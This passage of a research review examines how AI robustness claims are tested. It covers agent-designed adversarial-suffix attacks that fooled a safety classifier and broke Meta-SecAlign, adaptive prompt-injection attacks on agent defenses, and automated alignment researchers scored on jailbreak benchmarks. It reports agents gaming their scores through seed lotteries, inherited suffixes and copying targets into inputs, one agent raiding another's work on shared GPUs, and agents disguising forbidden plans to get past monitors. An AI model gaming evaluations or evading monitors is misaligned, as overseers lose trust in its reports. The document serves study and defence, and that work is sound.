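2. Propose a new variant.
3. Write it as code.
4. Run it on the cluster.
5. Inspect the result and plan the next variant.

The researchers then ran the agent's methods on targets it had never seen. For comparison, they tuned the 25 best library methods with Optuna, a standard program for optimizing settings, using 100 trials per method.

In one task, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that judges whether a message breaks a safety policy. The suffix had to make the model classify a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, the best agent-written method succeeded on 40% of these and the best existing method on at most 10%. In the revised version, the rates are 80% and 47.5%. One method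 that scored 40% in the first version scores 75% in the revised results, though an appendix still has the old figure. The agent's lead is large in both versions, but the changes show how much such rates depend on the details of a test.

In the other task, the target was ten random tokens. Random text has no pattern to exploit, so the researchers expected that only a better search could lower the loss. They then applied the resulting algorithms, unchanged, to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. In all 50 test cases, the best agent-written methods made the model produce a fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The best Optuna-tuned method succeeded in 41 cases (82%), although the first version of the paper listed only 56% for the best comparison method. The researchers included one of the methods that reached 100% partly because it did well on this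 test, which slightly favors it. But another method reached 98%.

Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta-SecAlign, but this time AI agents, rather than a person, designed the algorithm that broke it. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, and each run used five GPUs.

### What the agents invented

Panfilov and colleagues saw no fundamentally new algorithm. The agents mostly merged published methods and then adjusted the settings, and most versions were such adjustments. On the random targets, Claude's sixth attempt combined two library methods, one that searches over blends of tokens instead of actual tokens and one that rescales the gradients. This attempt already beat everything Optuna had found. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, arrived at the same combination in a separate run, and the two final algorithms differ only in a few settings. This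 suggests that the library largely determined the result. The newest ideas were ways to escape when the search got stuck, such as replacing some tokens at random.

In another experiment, agents started with only GCG, a widely used attack from 2023, instead of the whole library. During one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found that a Claude agent was using the same GPUs, looked up its current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

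The improvement was also uneven. Averaged over five models, Claude's best method had a held-out loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. But on Llama-2-7B, Claude's method had a loss of 4.49 and tuned GCG had 3.05, even though Claude had developed its methods partly on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, one of the library methods had a loss of 0.27 with its default settings, compared with 1.41 for Claude's. An attacker who kept both the library and the agent's methods would do better than one who kept only the agent's.

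The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do. They suspect their setup limited how inventive the agents could be, because agents could only test complete attacks, whereas a person would also test partial ideas along the way.

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) measures how much an agent's attacks improve when it can rewrite code. The agent edits a program that writes jailbreak prompts for models it can only query. In one comparison against GPT-4.1, the attacks in the last 13 of 30 rounds succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. However, the best single round reached 83% with templates and 85% with whole-program rewriting, so an attacker who kept only the best version would have gained little from letting the agent rewrite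 the whole program instead of just adding templates.

### How the agents gamed their score

In the task with the safeguard model, Claude lowered the loss on its one training request from 4.97 to 1.19 by improving the algorithm. After about 95 versions it stopped finding improvements and began to exploit the test instead.

- It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed.
- It searched for lucky random seeds, which lowered the loss to 0.60.
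- It started each run from the previous run's best suffix, which evaded the compute limit because every run inherited the work of all the earlier ones. The loss fell to 0.03.
- It tried swapping every token in the suffix.

Seed searching and inherited suffixes account for at least 92 of the 189 versions. These tricks didn't help much on the held-out requests, because a suffix tuned to one message often doesn't work on others. This let the researchers tell the tricks from real progress.

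Most of this behavior would be legitimate for an attacker. Someone trying to get one message past a filter can try as many seeds as they like and reuse their best attempt. The behavior was wrong only because the agent's job was to find a better algorithm within a fixed budget. If an agent were rewarded for breaking a particular defense, the tester would instead have to decide which of its extra resources the threat model allows.

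The random targets had their own loophole, which GPT-5.5 found within eight attempts. The suffix had 15 tokens and the target only ten, so the agent could put the target into the starting suffix, and the model then tended to repeat it. The next table gives the losses for each agent's best run on Qwen-2.5-7B and for one library method.

| Method | Loss on training targets | Loss on held-out targets |
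|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 with the shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 without it | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best library method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best library method, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Held-out targets did not expose the shortcut. It had the lowest held-out loss, because copying the answer into the input works just as well for a new random target. It failed only when the researchers moved to a different task, on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where it did worse than the best tuned method. GPT-5.5's honest version succeeded in 92% of cases there, though it beat the tuned method by only 5 cases out of 50, which could be chance. Testing on new targets therefore catches an agent that has memorized its training examples, but catching one that exploits the form of the task requires testing on a different form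 of task. The researchers found the shortcut by noticing what the agent had done, then told it to stop and left the result out of the main comparison.

### Untuned attacks as baselines

The paper's data also show that research on attacks has its own weak baselines. A researcher who proposes a new attack has to compare it with older ones, and the simplest way is to run them with their default settings. The table gives each method's average held-out loss over five models, before and after tuning with Optuna.

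| Method | Default settings | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG | 3.43 | 2.51 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |

After tuning, the 2023 attack GCG did almost exactly as well as the best untuned method in the library, which scored 3.23. Claude's best method beats untuned GCG by 2.58 but tuned I-GCG by only 0.66, so about three-quarters of its lead over untuned GCG would come from choosing a weak comparison. Panfilov and colleagues urge anyone who proposes an attack to compare it with tuned versions of existing attacks, or to give the new and existing attacks the same tuning.

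Their own comparison still favors the agents somewhat. Optuna tuned the methods on one model, while Claude worked on three. Tuning made ADC worse on average because the settings that suited Qwen did badly on Llama-2. The researchers also removed the parts of some methods that apply only to jailbreaking, such as terms that discourage refusals, to compare every method purely as a search algorithm. They warn that a method that ranks poorly here may still be a good jailbreak.

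### Surviving an automated attack as a minimum standard

Panfilov and colleagues propose that attacks found by such agents become the "minimum adversarial pressure" that any new defense should withstand. They argue that nobody should believe a defense's claims of robustness if it can't survive these attacks. This is a sound way to reject defenses, and designers have little excuse for skipping a test that costs a subscription and a few GPUs. It is harder to say what they can conclude when a defense survives.

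Claudini's algorithms need the model's weights, so designers can use them to test their own models, but outsiders can't use them to test closed ones. The algorithms also have no gradient to follow where the protection is a fixed program that limits an agent's actions, as in CaMeL. On Meta-SecAlign, the researchers fed the attack suffixes to the model directly as tokens. Some suffixes would become different tokens if written out as text and tokenized again, so an attacker who can only plant text might do worse.

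The attack on Meta-SecAlign was also not adaptive in the usual sense. The search used the defended model's gradients, but nobody changed the algorithm to suit the defense. The attack still worked, but it could easily fail against a defense that disrupts gradients, and the agents of 2025 could not repair such gradients. In the safeguard task, the agent did work on the model under test, but people had supplied the most specific idea, which was to force an output that skips the model's reasoning and goes straight to a verdict of "safe". The agent only had to find a better way to force that output.

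The standard would also depend on which agent the designer used. GLM-5.1 would have produced a weaker attack than a well-tuned library method, while Claude or Kimi would have produced a far stronger one. In either case, the designer could write that the defense had survived an automated research agent. A usable standard would have to name the agent, the library, the number of experiments and the compute for each, and somebody would have to update it as agents improve.

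In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that avoids two of these limits because it needs no weights and adapts to each defense. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a prompt injection and is told only how many of the user's possible requests it hijacked. It then guesses what kind of defense is running and writes another, with six tries for each goal. Against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% for the filter PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% for the filter DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% for Protect AI's detector. CaMeL and ROPE, two defenses that track where each piece of information came from, largely held. Ma and several colleagues also built ROPE, so its test was not independent.

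AutoDojo may be too weak to test some of these defenses. It beat PIGuard only 4.6% of the time on agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas the search attack of Nasr and colleagues beat PIGuard 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures are not directly comparable because the tests used different models and tasks, but Nasr's attacker had far more tries and better feedback. AutoDojo also does worse than AgentDojo's fixed attack in a few cases, mostly against weak defenses, because its rules require the new text to differ from every attack it started from. A tester would need to run both attacks and count a success if either one works.

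*APEX* (2026), which proposes another defense for agents, shows how a designer can notice such a weak attack. It reports that AutoDojo barely improved on the original fixed attacks when DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran the agent. The paper leaves this setting out of its adaptive tests because the attack put too little pressure on the defense. Including it would have let the paper claim that the defense survived another adaptive attack. The designers noticed the problem by comparing AutoDojo with a simpler attack, but such a comparison can't reveal that both attacks are weak.

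Using several attacking models reduces the risk of missing successful attacks. In their benchmark of attacks on AI agents, Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models and found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model had found. The three models together had three times the budget of one, so some of the gain came from extra attempts. The rest presumably came from differences between the models. In that case, a test that uses only one model would miss attacks that another would find.

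## An automated alignment researcher scored on jailbreak benchmarks

The agents in the previous section wrote attacks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) instead had agents train bad behavior out of small language models. The study covers ten kinds of failure, including complying with jailbreaks and obeying prompt injections. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and a program scored every method they tried, so their reward included resistance to attack.

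### How the agents work

For each failure, four agents first survey the literature and write a shared guide to known methods. Five research agents then work on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. Each agent repeats these steps.

1. Read the guide, the leaderboard and the other agents' findings, search the web, and choose a training method.
2. Write a program that carries out the method, and a short paper that describes it without any results.
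3. Submit both to monitors, which are also language models and which approve or reject the method.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Hand the trained weights to a separate evaluator, which returns the scores.
6. Post the result and the code for the other agents to build on.

Each agent starts every round in a fresh session, and its only memory of earlier rounds is a file of notes. It may use almost any training technique, but the training text may not come from the agent or from a larger model. Most methods therefore train the target model on its own answers, filtered by simple rules. To defend against jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety fine-tuning with changes to the refusal direction, the feature that abliteration removes.

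### The score

Each failure has three to five benchmarks. Suppose the untrained model scores $s_0$ on one of them and the trained model scores $s$, where 1 is perfect. The share of the gap that training has closed is

$$c=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0},$$

and the agent's overall score on $k$ benchmarks is the geometric mean $(c_1c_2\cdots c_k)^{1/k}$. If any benchmark stays at or below its starting point, the overall score is zero.

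In this invented example, a model faces three kinds of jailbreak, and the table shows how often it resists each.

| Attack | Before training | After training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Roleplay | 60% | 92% | 80% |
| Rewrite | 50% | 50% | 0% |

An ordinary average of the shares would be 43%, but the geometric mean is $(0.5\times 0.8\times 0)^{1/3}=0$, so the agent scores zero if it ignores the hardest benchmark. If resistance to rewrites rose to 55%, the third share would be 10% and the score would be 34%.

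The score is very sensitive near zero. The benchmarks average around 200 test examples each. If the model resisted one more of 200 rewrites, the third share would be 1% and the overall score would rise from 0 to 16%. A method that did nothing to help the model resist rewrites would score at least 16% about half the time by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that a score slightly above zero is not evidence of a safety gain. On deception, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard did worse than the untrained model in a separate audit.

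The geometric mean also differs from the worst-case figure that researchers use for image classifiers, which is the share of inputs that survive every attack. If the three benchmarks in the example used the same requests, between 12% and 50% of those requests would survive all three attacks after training, depending on how much the failures overlapped. The geometric mean rewards progress on each attack but doesn't measure this share.

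### Fixed attacks and fresh ones

According to Chen and colleagues, the jailbreak benchmarks wrap harmful requests in three kinds of attack: adversarial suffixes, roleplay personas, and rewrites that keep a request's meaning but make it look different. The requests come from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two standard collections. JailbreakBench also supplies ready-made jailbreaks, including suffixes already optimized with GCG and rewrites produced by PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewords requests for another. The published lists of attacks differ slightly. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, lists persona jailbreaks where the revised version lists suffixes.

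The evidence indicates that these attacks are fixed. Chen and colleagues describe no step that optimizes an attack against a newly trained model, and they call their benchmarks static when they discuss the study's limits. A benchmark also had to finish within about 30 minutes to qualify, which would leave little time for the long searches that broke published defenses. Every jailbreak defense therefore faced the same existing attacks, which nobody had tuned against it.

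The prompt-injection benchmarks are similar. One is a published collection, and two come from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people wrote injections to defeat one another's defenses. Those attacks took some ingenuity, but people didn't write them to target the models in this study.

To check that the attacks had some effect, Chen and colleagues included a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 90% on it, so more than a tenth of the attacks had to work before training. That is a low bar compared with tests of image classifiers.

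Two tests supplement the scored benchmarks. The first is a held-out benchmark that the agents never see, which must measure the same failure on different material. For jailbreaks, it is StrongREJECT with a kind of jailbreak that is absent from the scored benchmarks. For prompt injection, it is InjecAgent, in which the model uses tools as an agent would. The held-out benchmark shows whether a method works only against the scored attacks, but it is also a fixed set that nobody adapts to the trained model.

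The second test is Petri, a tool in which one language model plays a user and tries to provoke bad behavior from a target model over one, three or five turns. For jailbreaks, the instructions ask this auditor to invent a new disguise for a clearly harmful request. The auditor is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another run of the same model then rates the target's worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark, not Petri, to choose among the leading methods, so Petri is an independent test in the main experiments.

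Petri is the closest the study comes to an adaptive attack, because the auditor writes new text and can respond to the target's answers. But with at most five turns, it is much weaker than the search attack of Nasr and colleagues, which uses 800 queries. Chen and colleagues also don't mention telling the auditor anything about how the agents trained the target. A language model judges the answers, so the errors Schwinn and colleagues found in such judges could affect these scores too.

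### Results on jailbreaks and prompt injection

Chen and colleagues plotted the score of every method in the first version of the paper. The table gives the figures for the two attack-related failures.

| | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Model the agents trained | Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | Qwen3.5-2B (2 billion) |
| Methods tried | 152 | 151 |
| Gap closed by the best method | 67% | 79% |
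| Gap closed by the best usable human idea | 10% | 2% |
| Larger model used to check the method | Olmo 7B | Qwen 4B |

Even on the fixed attacks, if half of all attempts had succeeded on every jailbreak benchmark before training, a 67% reduction would still let about one in six succeed. For each of the ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, and the method the researchers selected for further tests also helped on the larger model.

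The trained models did better in the Petri audits for almost every failure and number of turns. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, running 100 audits on each. The average harm rating was 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for a method from the middle of the leaderboard, and 2.1 for the winner. So the agents did change the model's behavior on new injections. The winner did only slightly better than the middle method, perhaps because the model had nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, though the researchers list other explanations and audited too few methods to choose between them.

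The comparison with people is much less informative. The human ideas came from 28 researchers with papers on the relevant failures, who had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck also raises it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

Another experiment shows how easily agents overfit to a fixed set of attacks. Chen and colleagues let a team train against only one prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark, and it did worse than the untrained model on another. They then ran three teams on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Each team's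 winning method barely changed results, on average, on the benchmarks it had not seen.

Some of these methods simply made the model refuse more. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a check on harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed. In the worst case, the model answered 6% of harmless requests, below the required minimum of 58%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should train against as many benchmarks as possible. That is sensible, and the main runs, which each used at least three benchmarks, did generalize better. But the only new material they were tested on was one more fixed benchmark and a short audit. The single-benchmark teams had overfitted even without an attacker trying to exploit the weakness, and an adaptive attacker would look for the inputs that training had missed.

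### The cost in ability

To pass, a method had to avoid a significant drop on three tests, one each for general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Each test has 200 to 300 questions, so it misses any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. The training may directly cause part of the drop, since a model that learns to ignore planted instructions may also ignore some of the user's.

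Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its public summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues are more careful in the revised paper. They say that the methods "largely" preserve general ability and that the check only rules out a collapse.

### Safeguards against gaming

The agents in *Claudini* had gamed their score in several ways, and Chen and colleagues built their system to prevent this. An agent submits a trained model rather than a list of answers, and never sees the test questions. The held-out data is owned by a separate user account, and the agents' processes can't read it. One monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or text from a larger model. Another checks that the agent's short paper describes what the code does. The agent can't revise the paper to invent a better explanation once the results arrive.

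After each run, Claude Sonnet 5 read the agents' complete records, including their reasoning, and rated each part for suspicious behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged parts. The two models found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and some of the 39 involved more than one kind of cheating.

| Kind of cheating | Methods |
|---|---|
| Submitting an unchanged method again in hope of a luckier score | 26 |
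| Building training data that copies a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Disguising a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer | 8 |

One agent described the first trick as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". It was the only trick that worked, and a single lucky repeat of an already good method reached the top three on its leaderboard. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as a method. An attacker may legitimately keep the best of several runs, but a defender who does the same with a test raises the score without improving the defense.

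The 2.4% covers only the cheating the monitors found. The monitors came from the same company as the agents and might miss the same things. Chen and colleagues also say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and they expect that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation or tamper with the scoring.

The most useful safeguard is that the agents didn't choose the attacks, so none of them could raise its score by leaving out the strongest one. But the agents knew from the briefing which benchmarks would count, and no rule barred them from training on similar attacks. Across the ten failures, 41% of the methods added material such as planted instructions, jailbreak suffixes or false premises to their training examples. This is ordinary research practice, so no monitor would flag it, but training on known attacks had already failed for Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign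 once an attacker adapted.

### What the study leaves untested

The results support the limited claim that agents can, within two days, find training methods that make small models more resistant to known attacks, and that part of the improvement carries over to a different set of known attacks, to somewhat larger models and to short audits with new text. The revised title, which refers to "well-characterized" failures, fits this claim better than the earlier one, which referred to "reliably" mitigating failures.

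Chen and colleagues did not measure how well the trained model resists an attacker who adapts to it, for example by running GCG on the new weights or by letting a language model search for several hundred queries with feedback. They had the weights and could have run both attacks on the few winning methods, where the time limit on scoring did not apply. The 67% score is therefore not an estimate of robustness, and the score under an adaptive attack may be far lower. They published their code and benchmarks, so other researchers can repeat the training and then attack the result.

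The paper's list of limitations is frank but doesn't mention adaptive attacks. It says that benchmarks and audits are only stand-ins for misbehavior in real use, that the researchers checked only a few abilities, that further training on other tasks might undo the gains, and that the approach may not extend to research whose results are hard to check.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, using roughly 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But here the agent was optimizing the Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent test. The result shows that an agent can improve a large model's audit score, but not whether that model would resist attacks the auditor didn't try.

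### Errors that nobody detects

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such gaps are a general danger of automating safety research, even if the agents are honest. Much safety research, they say, consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will make the mistakes the reviewers are least likely to notice. A team could then collect a lot of convincing evidence that a dangerous model is safe.

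Chen and colleagues cite this argument to explain why their task is safer to automate. In the first version, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. They later changed this to say that pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations decide, rather than open-ended human judgment. The change is justified, because people had to decide beforehand that a set of old jailbreaks was a fair substitute for an attacker. If that decision is wrong, the agents optimize for the wrong thing about 150 times per failure, even if the program computes the score perfectly.

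Bowkis and colleagues also warn about pieces of evidence that share a hidden weakness. In a made-up example, a defense passes three tests, each of which would wrongly pass a weak defense 20% of the time. If the tests make independent mistakes, the chance that all three pass a weak defense is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If they all go wrong for the same reason, it is still 20%. The scored jailbreaks, the held-out benchmark and the audit differ in their requests, wording and judges, but none of them includes a sustained search for attacks on the trained model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent successes would be.

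Their argument is mostly theoretical, and they worry most about properties that nobody can safely test before deployment, such as whether a very capable model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Robustness is one of the easier cases because researchers can attack a small defended model as hard as they like without putting anyone at risk. They discovered most of the mistaken claims about earlier defenses this way, but often only after publication, sometimes years later, and each time somebody had to decide that the defense was worth attacking. Agents that produce 150 methods in two days will give the few people who do this work many more defenses to check.

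## What made the attacks weak, and how far the comparison with weak baselines holds

In almost every case so far, a defense's developers also chose the attacks that tested it, and other people later showed that those attacks were weak. The table gives the time between a defense's publication or acceptance and the re-test that exposed the problem, except for SAP, where it gives the time between the faulty re-test and its correction.

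| Case | Who chose the attack | How it was weak | Who found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven image defenses, ICLR 2018 | Designers | Optimizer failed silently; designers ruled out stronger attacks as too slow | Athalye and colleagues | Three days after acceptance |
| SAP, one of the seven | Re-testers | Attack ran on a faulty copy | SAP's lead author and Carlini | More than two and a half years |
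| Thirteen defenses (twelve for images, one for speech), 2020 | Designers | Wrong objective, too few steps or no tailoring | Tramèr and colleagues | Under two years |
| A 2021 image defense | Designers | Optimizer failed silently; too few steps | Zimmermann and colleagues | About a year |
| Twelve language-model defenses | Designers | Fixed or generic attacks, small budget | Nasr and colleagues | Three months to almost two years |
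| RMU unlearning | Designers | Mostly questions and jailbreaks, although attackers can fine-tune published weights | Łucki and colleagues; Deeb and Roger | Under a year |
| TAR | Designers | One run per attack, many near-identical attacks, unusual question format | Qi and colleagues | Under a year |
| Jailbreak tests on HarmBench requests | Researchers testing jailbreaks | Judges counted harmless answers as harmful | Schwinn and co-authors | About two years after HarmBench appeared |
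| Jailbreak fixes by AI agents, 2026 | Researchers who set up the agents | Fixed collections of old attacks | Apparently nobody has tried an adaptive attack yet | Open |

How long a defense lasted mostly depended on when somebody tried to break it. Spotlighting had been public for 19 months when Nasr and colleagues attacked it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their search usually needed about 14 queries.

### Six kinds of weakness

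**An optimizer that failed silently.** The attack stops making progress although a successful input exists, and the program's output is the same as it would be for a robust defense. Tramèr and colleagues describe a related fault, an inconsistent objective, which even a perfect optimizer could optimize without finding a successful attack. One of their thirteen cases was a detector of adversarial recordings for speech recognition, which transcribes the first half of a recording and checks that the result matches the first half of the full transcript. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, but these did not always succeed even with no limit on the change to the recording, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that something was wrong. After they corrected several details, mainly how the attack calculated the first half of the transcript, it succeeded every time. It needed a median change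 of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 for an undefended system. Such faults are the easiest to catch, because a tester who doesn't know how to break the defense can still check whether the attack succeeds with no limit on changes, or whether it finds a planted adversarial example.

**The attack may not be tailored to the defense.** An attack can work on ordinary models and still miss a weakness that a defense introduces or fails to fix. Another of the thirteen defenses compresses each image by keeping only its strongest frequency components, and its designers did not analyze adaptive attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues included the compression in the attack, the attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. A generic check of the optimizer may not reveal this kind of weakness, so someone has to read the defense and work out what an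 attack on it would need.

Some attacks were weak because their budget was too small. One ensemble defense, published in 2019, was first tested with an attack that took ten small steps, and the same attack did far more damage when run for longer. Doubling the number of steps often exposes this problem, but not always, since relearning attacks on unlearned models sometimes worked better when they were short. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an essay on why attacks against language models are hard to study, adds that tests of fine-tuning safeguards leave more room for error than tests on images. The attacker has more settings to tune and searches over the model's weights, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the values in an image.

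**Some tests gave the attacker less access than a real attacker would have.** The ICLR 2018 paper on input transformations credited its defense's success largely to random choices the attacker didn't know, but an attacker who knew only their distribution could average over them. TAR's tests left out attacks that need no fine-tuning. Limiting the attacker's access is a fault only when the claim goes beyond what was tested. A company that keeps its weights private, for example, may reasonably test only attacks that send text to the model.

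**Attacks already used in building the defense.** A defense trained on known attacks will usually stop them, so testing it on the same attacks shows little. Nasr and colleagues point out that overfitting to known cases still brings some benefit in most machine learning, but an attacker deliberately looks for cases the training missed. They add that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. PIGuard was an exception on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against it and it was also the hardest of the defenses to break.

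**Faulty scoring.** A judge that counts harmless answers as harmful makes a defense look weaker than it is. Rando and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge. The filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers, so the defense can score almost perfectly without stopping them. The choice of measure can also make a defense look stronger than it is. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the detector Attention Tracker separated attacks from ordinary text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of attacks on another benchmark. It missed all of them when the attacker changed only the separators around the injected text.

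### What survived

Among image defenses, adversarial training and defenses with proofs have held up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the limits of both. Adversarial training becomes harder as models grow, protects poorly against kinds of change it was not trained on, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The best-known defenses with proofs average a classifier's answers over random noise, and their proofs typically cover only changes smaller than some that people cannot see.

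For language models, the protections with the best results are programs that limit what an agent may do, code that checks outputs for a known secret, and training data with the dangerous material removed. Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using CaMeL, a protection of the first kind, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used almost three times as many tokens.

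None of these methods depends on recognizing a particular attack. Adversarial training generates new attacks at every training step, and a robustness proof covers every input change up to a given size. CaMeL restricts actions regardless of the injected text, and filtering the training data reduces the dangerous knowledge an attacker can recover. Their designers also made fairly limited claims, such as only 16% accuracy under attack for cascade adversarial training.

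However, the evidence for these successes is uneven. Outsiders have attacked adversarial training for years, but only the designers of data filtering have tested it against long fine-tuning attacks. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has run a standard set of independent adaptive attacks on programs such as CaMeL. CaMeL's designers showed that information can leak past it indirectly.

### Why the failure rates do not cover all defenses

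Seven of nine, thirteen of thirteen and most of twelve are not estimates of how often published defenses fail, because the defenses tested were not a representative sample. The 2018 study left out defenses with proofs, and the 2025 study left out defenses like CaMeL. Tramèr and colleagues chose one defense for each idea, though they reported every defense they initially selected, whatever the result.

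These choices could bias the failure rates in either direction. Leaving out the defenses hardest to attack raises the rate. Choosing papers accepted at leading conferences may lower it, if reviewers reject the worst evaluations. A researcher who tries to break a defense and fails has less to publish, so successful attacks are probably overrepresented. The choices also reflect the interests of a small group. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the re-tests of 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2025.

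Broader samples show smaller average losses. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for only about a quarter of the models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports that replacing the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one raised the average attack success rate by 20.1 points on one small model and by only 11.5 on another. Neither sample shows how many of the defenses would hold up against an expert attacker.

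Other papers that repeat the figures tend to omit the qualifications. For example, Narisetty and colleagues write in their abstract that adaptive attacks broke twelve defenses more than 90% of the time, but the rate was that high for most of the twelve, not all.

### A baseline that caught up with five years of progress

Research on recommender systems, which predict how a person will rate a film or a product, has a well-documented case of a weak baseline. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) examined MovieLens 10M, a standard collection of film ratings, in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*. Researchers measure a method by its root mean square error, the typical size of its mistakes, so lower is better. Matrix factorization is an older method that describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. For five years, papers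 at leading conferences had reported steady improvements over it.

The papers reported an error of 0.8197 for Bayesian matrix factorization, one version of the old method. The best new method, from 2017, had an error of 0.7634. Rendle and colleagues set up Bayesian matrix factorization carefully and got 0.7633, which erased the claimed gain of 0.056. After they added refinements that had been known for about a decade, the error fell to 0.7485, lower than any reported for a new method.

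Two of the published baselines were essentially the same method under different names, but their errors were 0.8256 and 0.803, and only the setup could explain the difference. This was a warning sign like those for image defenses, which also come from comparing two results that should agree or come out in a known order.

Standard precautions did not help. One paper reported that the baseline's error varied by only 0.0004 between runs, but those runs all used the same poor setup. Similarly, testing a weak attack on more images does not make it stronger. Rerunning the published code would have reproduced the wrong figure. Tuning had not been enough either. Rendle and colleagues suspect that researchers searched too narrow a range of settings and overlooked details such as whether to shuffle the training data. The same detail had made the attack on RepNoise look weaker than it was.

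In both fields, authors decide how strong a baseline or attack their own work has to beat. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) says that researchers have "total control over the baselines" and can easily give their own method an unfair advantage even in good faith. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) tuned both the baselines and the proposed methods for image classification with little data. The baselines greatly improved on their published results, while the proposed methods mostly improved much less, presumably because their inventors had already tuned them. Designers of defenses likewise tune the defense until it withstands the attack and seldom put the same effort into the attack.

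Weak baselines remain common. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), 67.1% of the analyzed papers included at least one result for a method that was significantly worse than what another paper had already reported for the same method. Re-tests of defenses cannot give a rate like this for a whole collection of papers, because they require new experiments, while a better published result can simply be looked up. Weak baselines can also make AI agents' gains look larger. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), which measures how well agents speed up software, the best version of one program ran 10.6 times as fast as the unoptimized starting file but only 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline.

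### Where the comparison breaks down

The problems of weak baselines and weak attacks have the same mathematical form. If $E_h$ is a baseline's error with setup $h$, its best error is $E^*=\min_h E_h$, and every run gives an upper bound on $E^*$, just as every attack gives an upper bound on true robustness. But a baseline is one known method, and people can usually tell when they have nearly reached its limit. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, participants published better and better results for plain matrix factorization. Its error on the contest's quiz set fell from 0.9094 to 0.8998 with one training procedure and 0.8985 with another. Since the two procedures ended so close together, they are probably near the best the method can do. Rendle and colleagues attribute these improvements partly to the contest's incentives, since it rewarded a low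 error achieved by any method, whereas journals and conferences seldom want better results from old methods.

An attack has no such recognizable limit, because the attacker may use any method the threat model allows. Nasr and colleagues' search attack usually stopped improving early, yet participants in the human contest broke scenarios that it had missed. Stopping too early also leads to larger errors with attacks than with baselines. A baseline that is tuned slightly too little will usually be slightly too weak, but one missed attack can mean that a defense with a measured accuracy of 60% has a true accuracy of zero.

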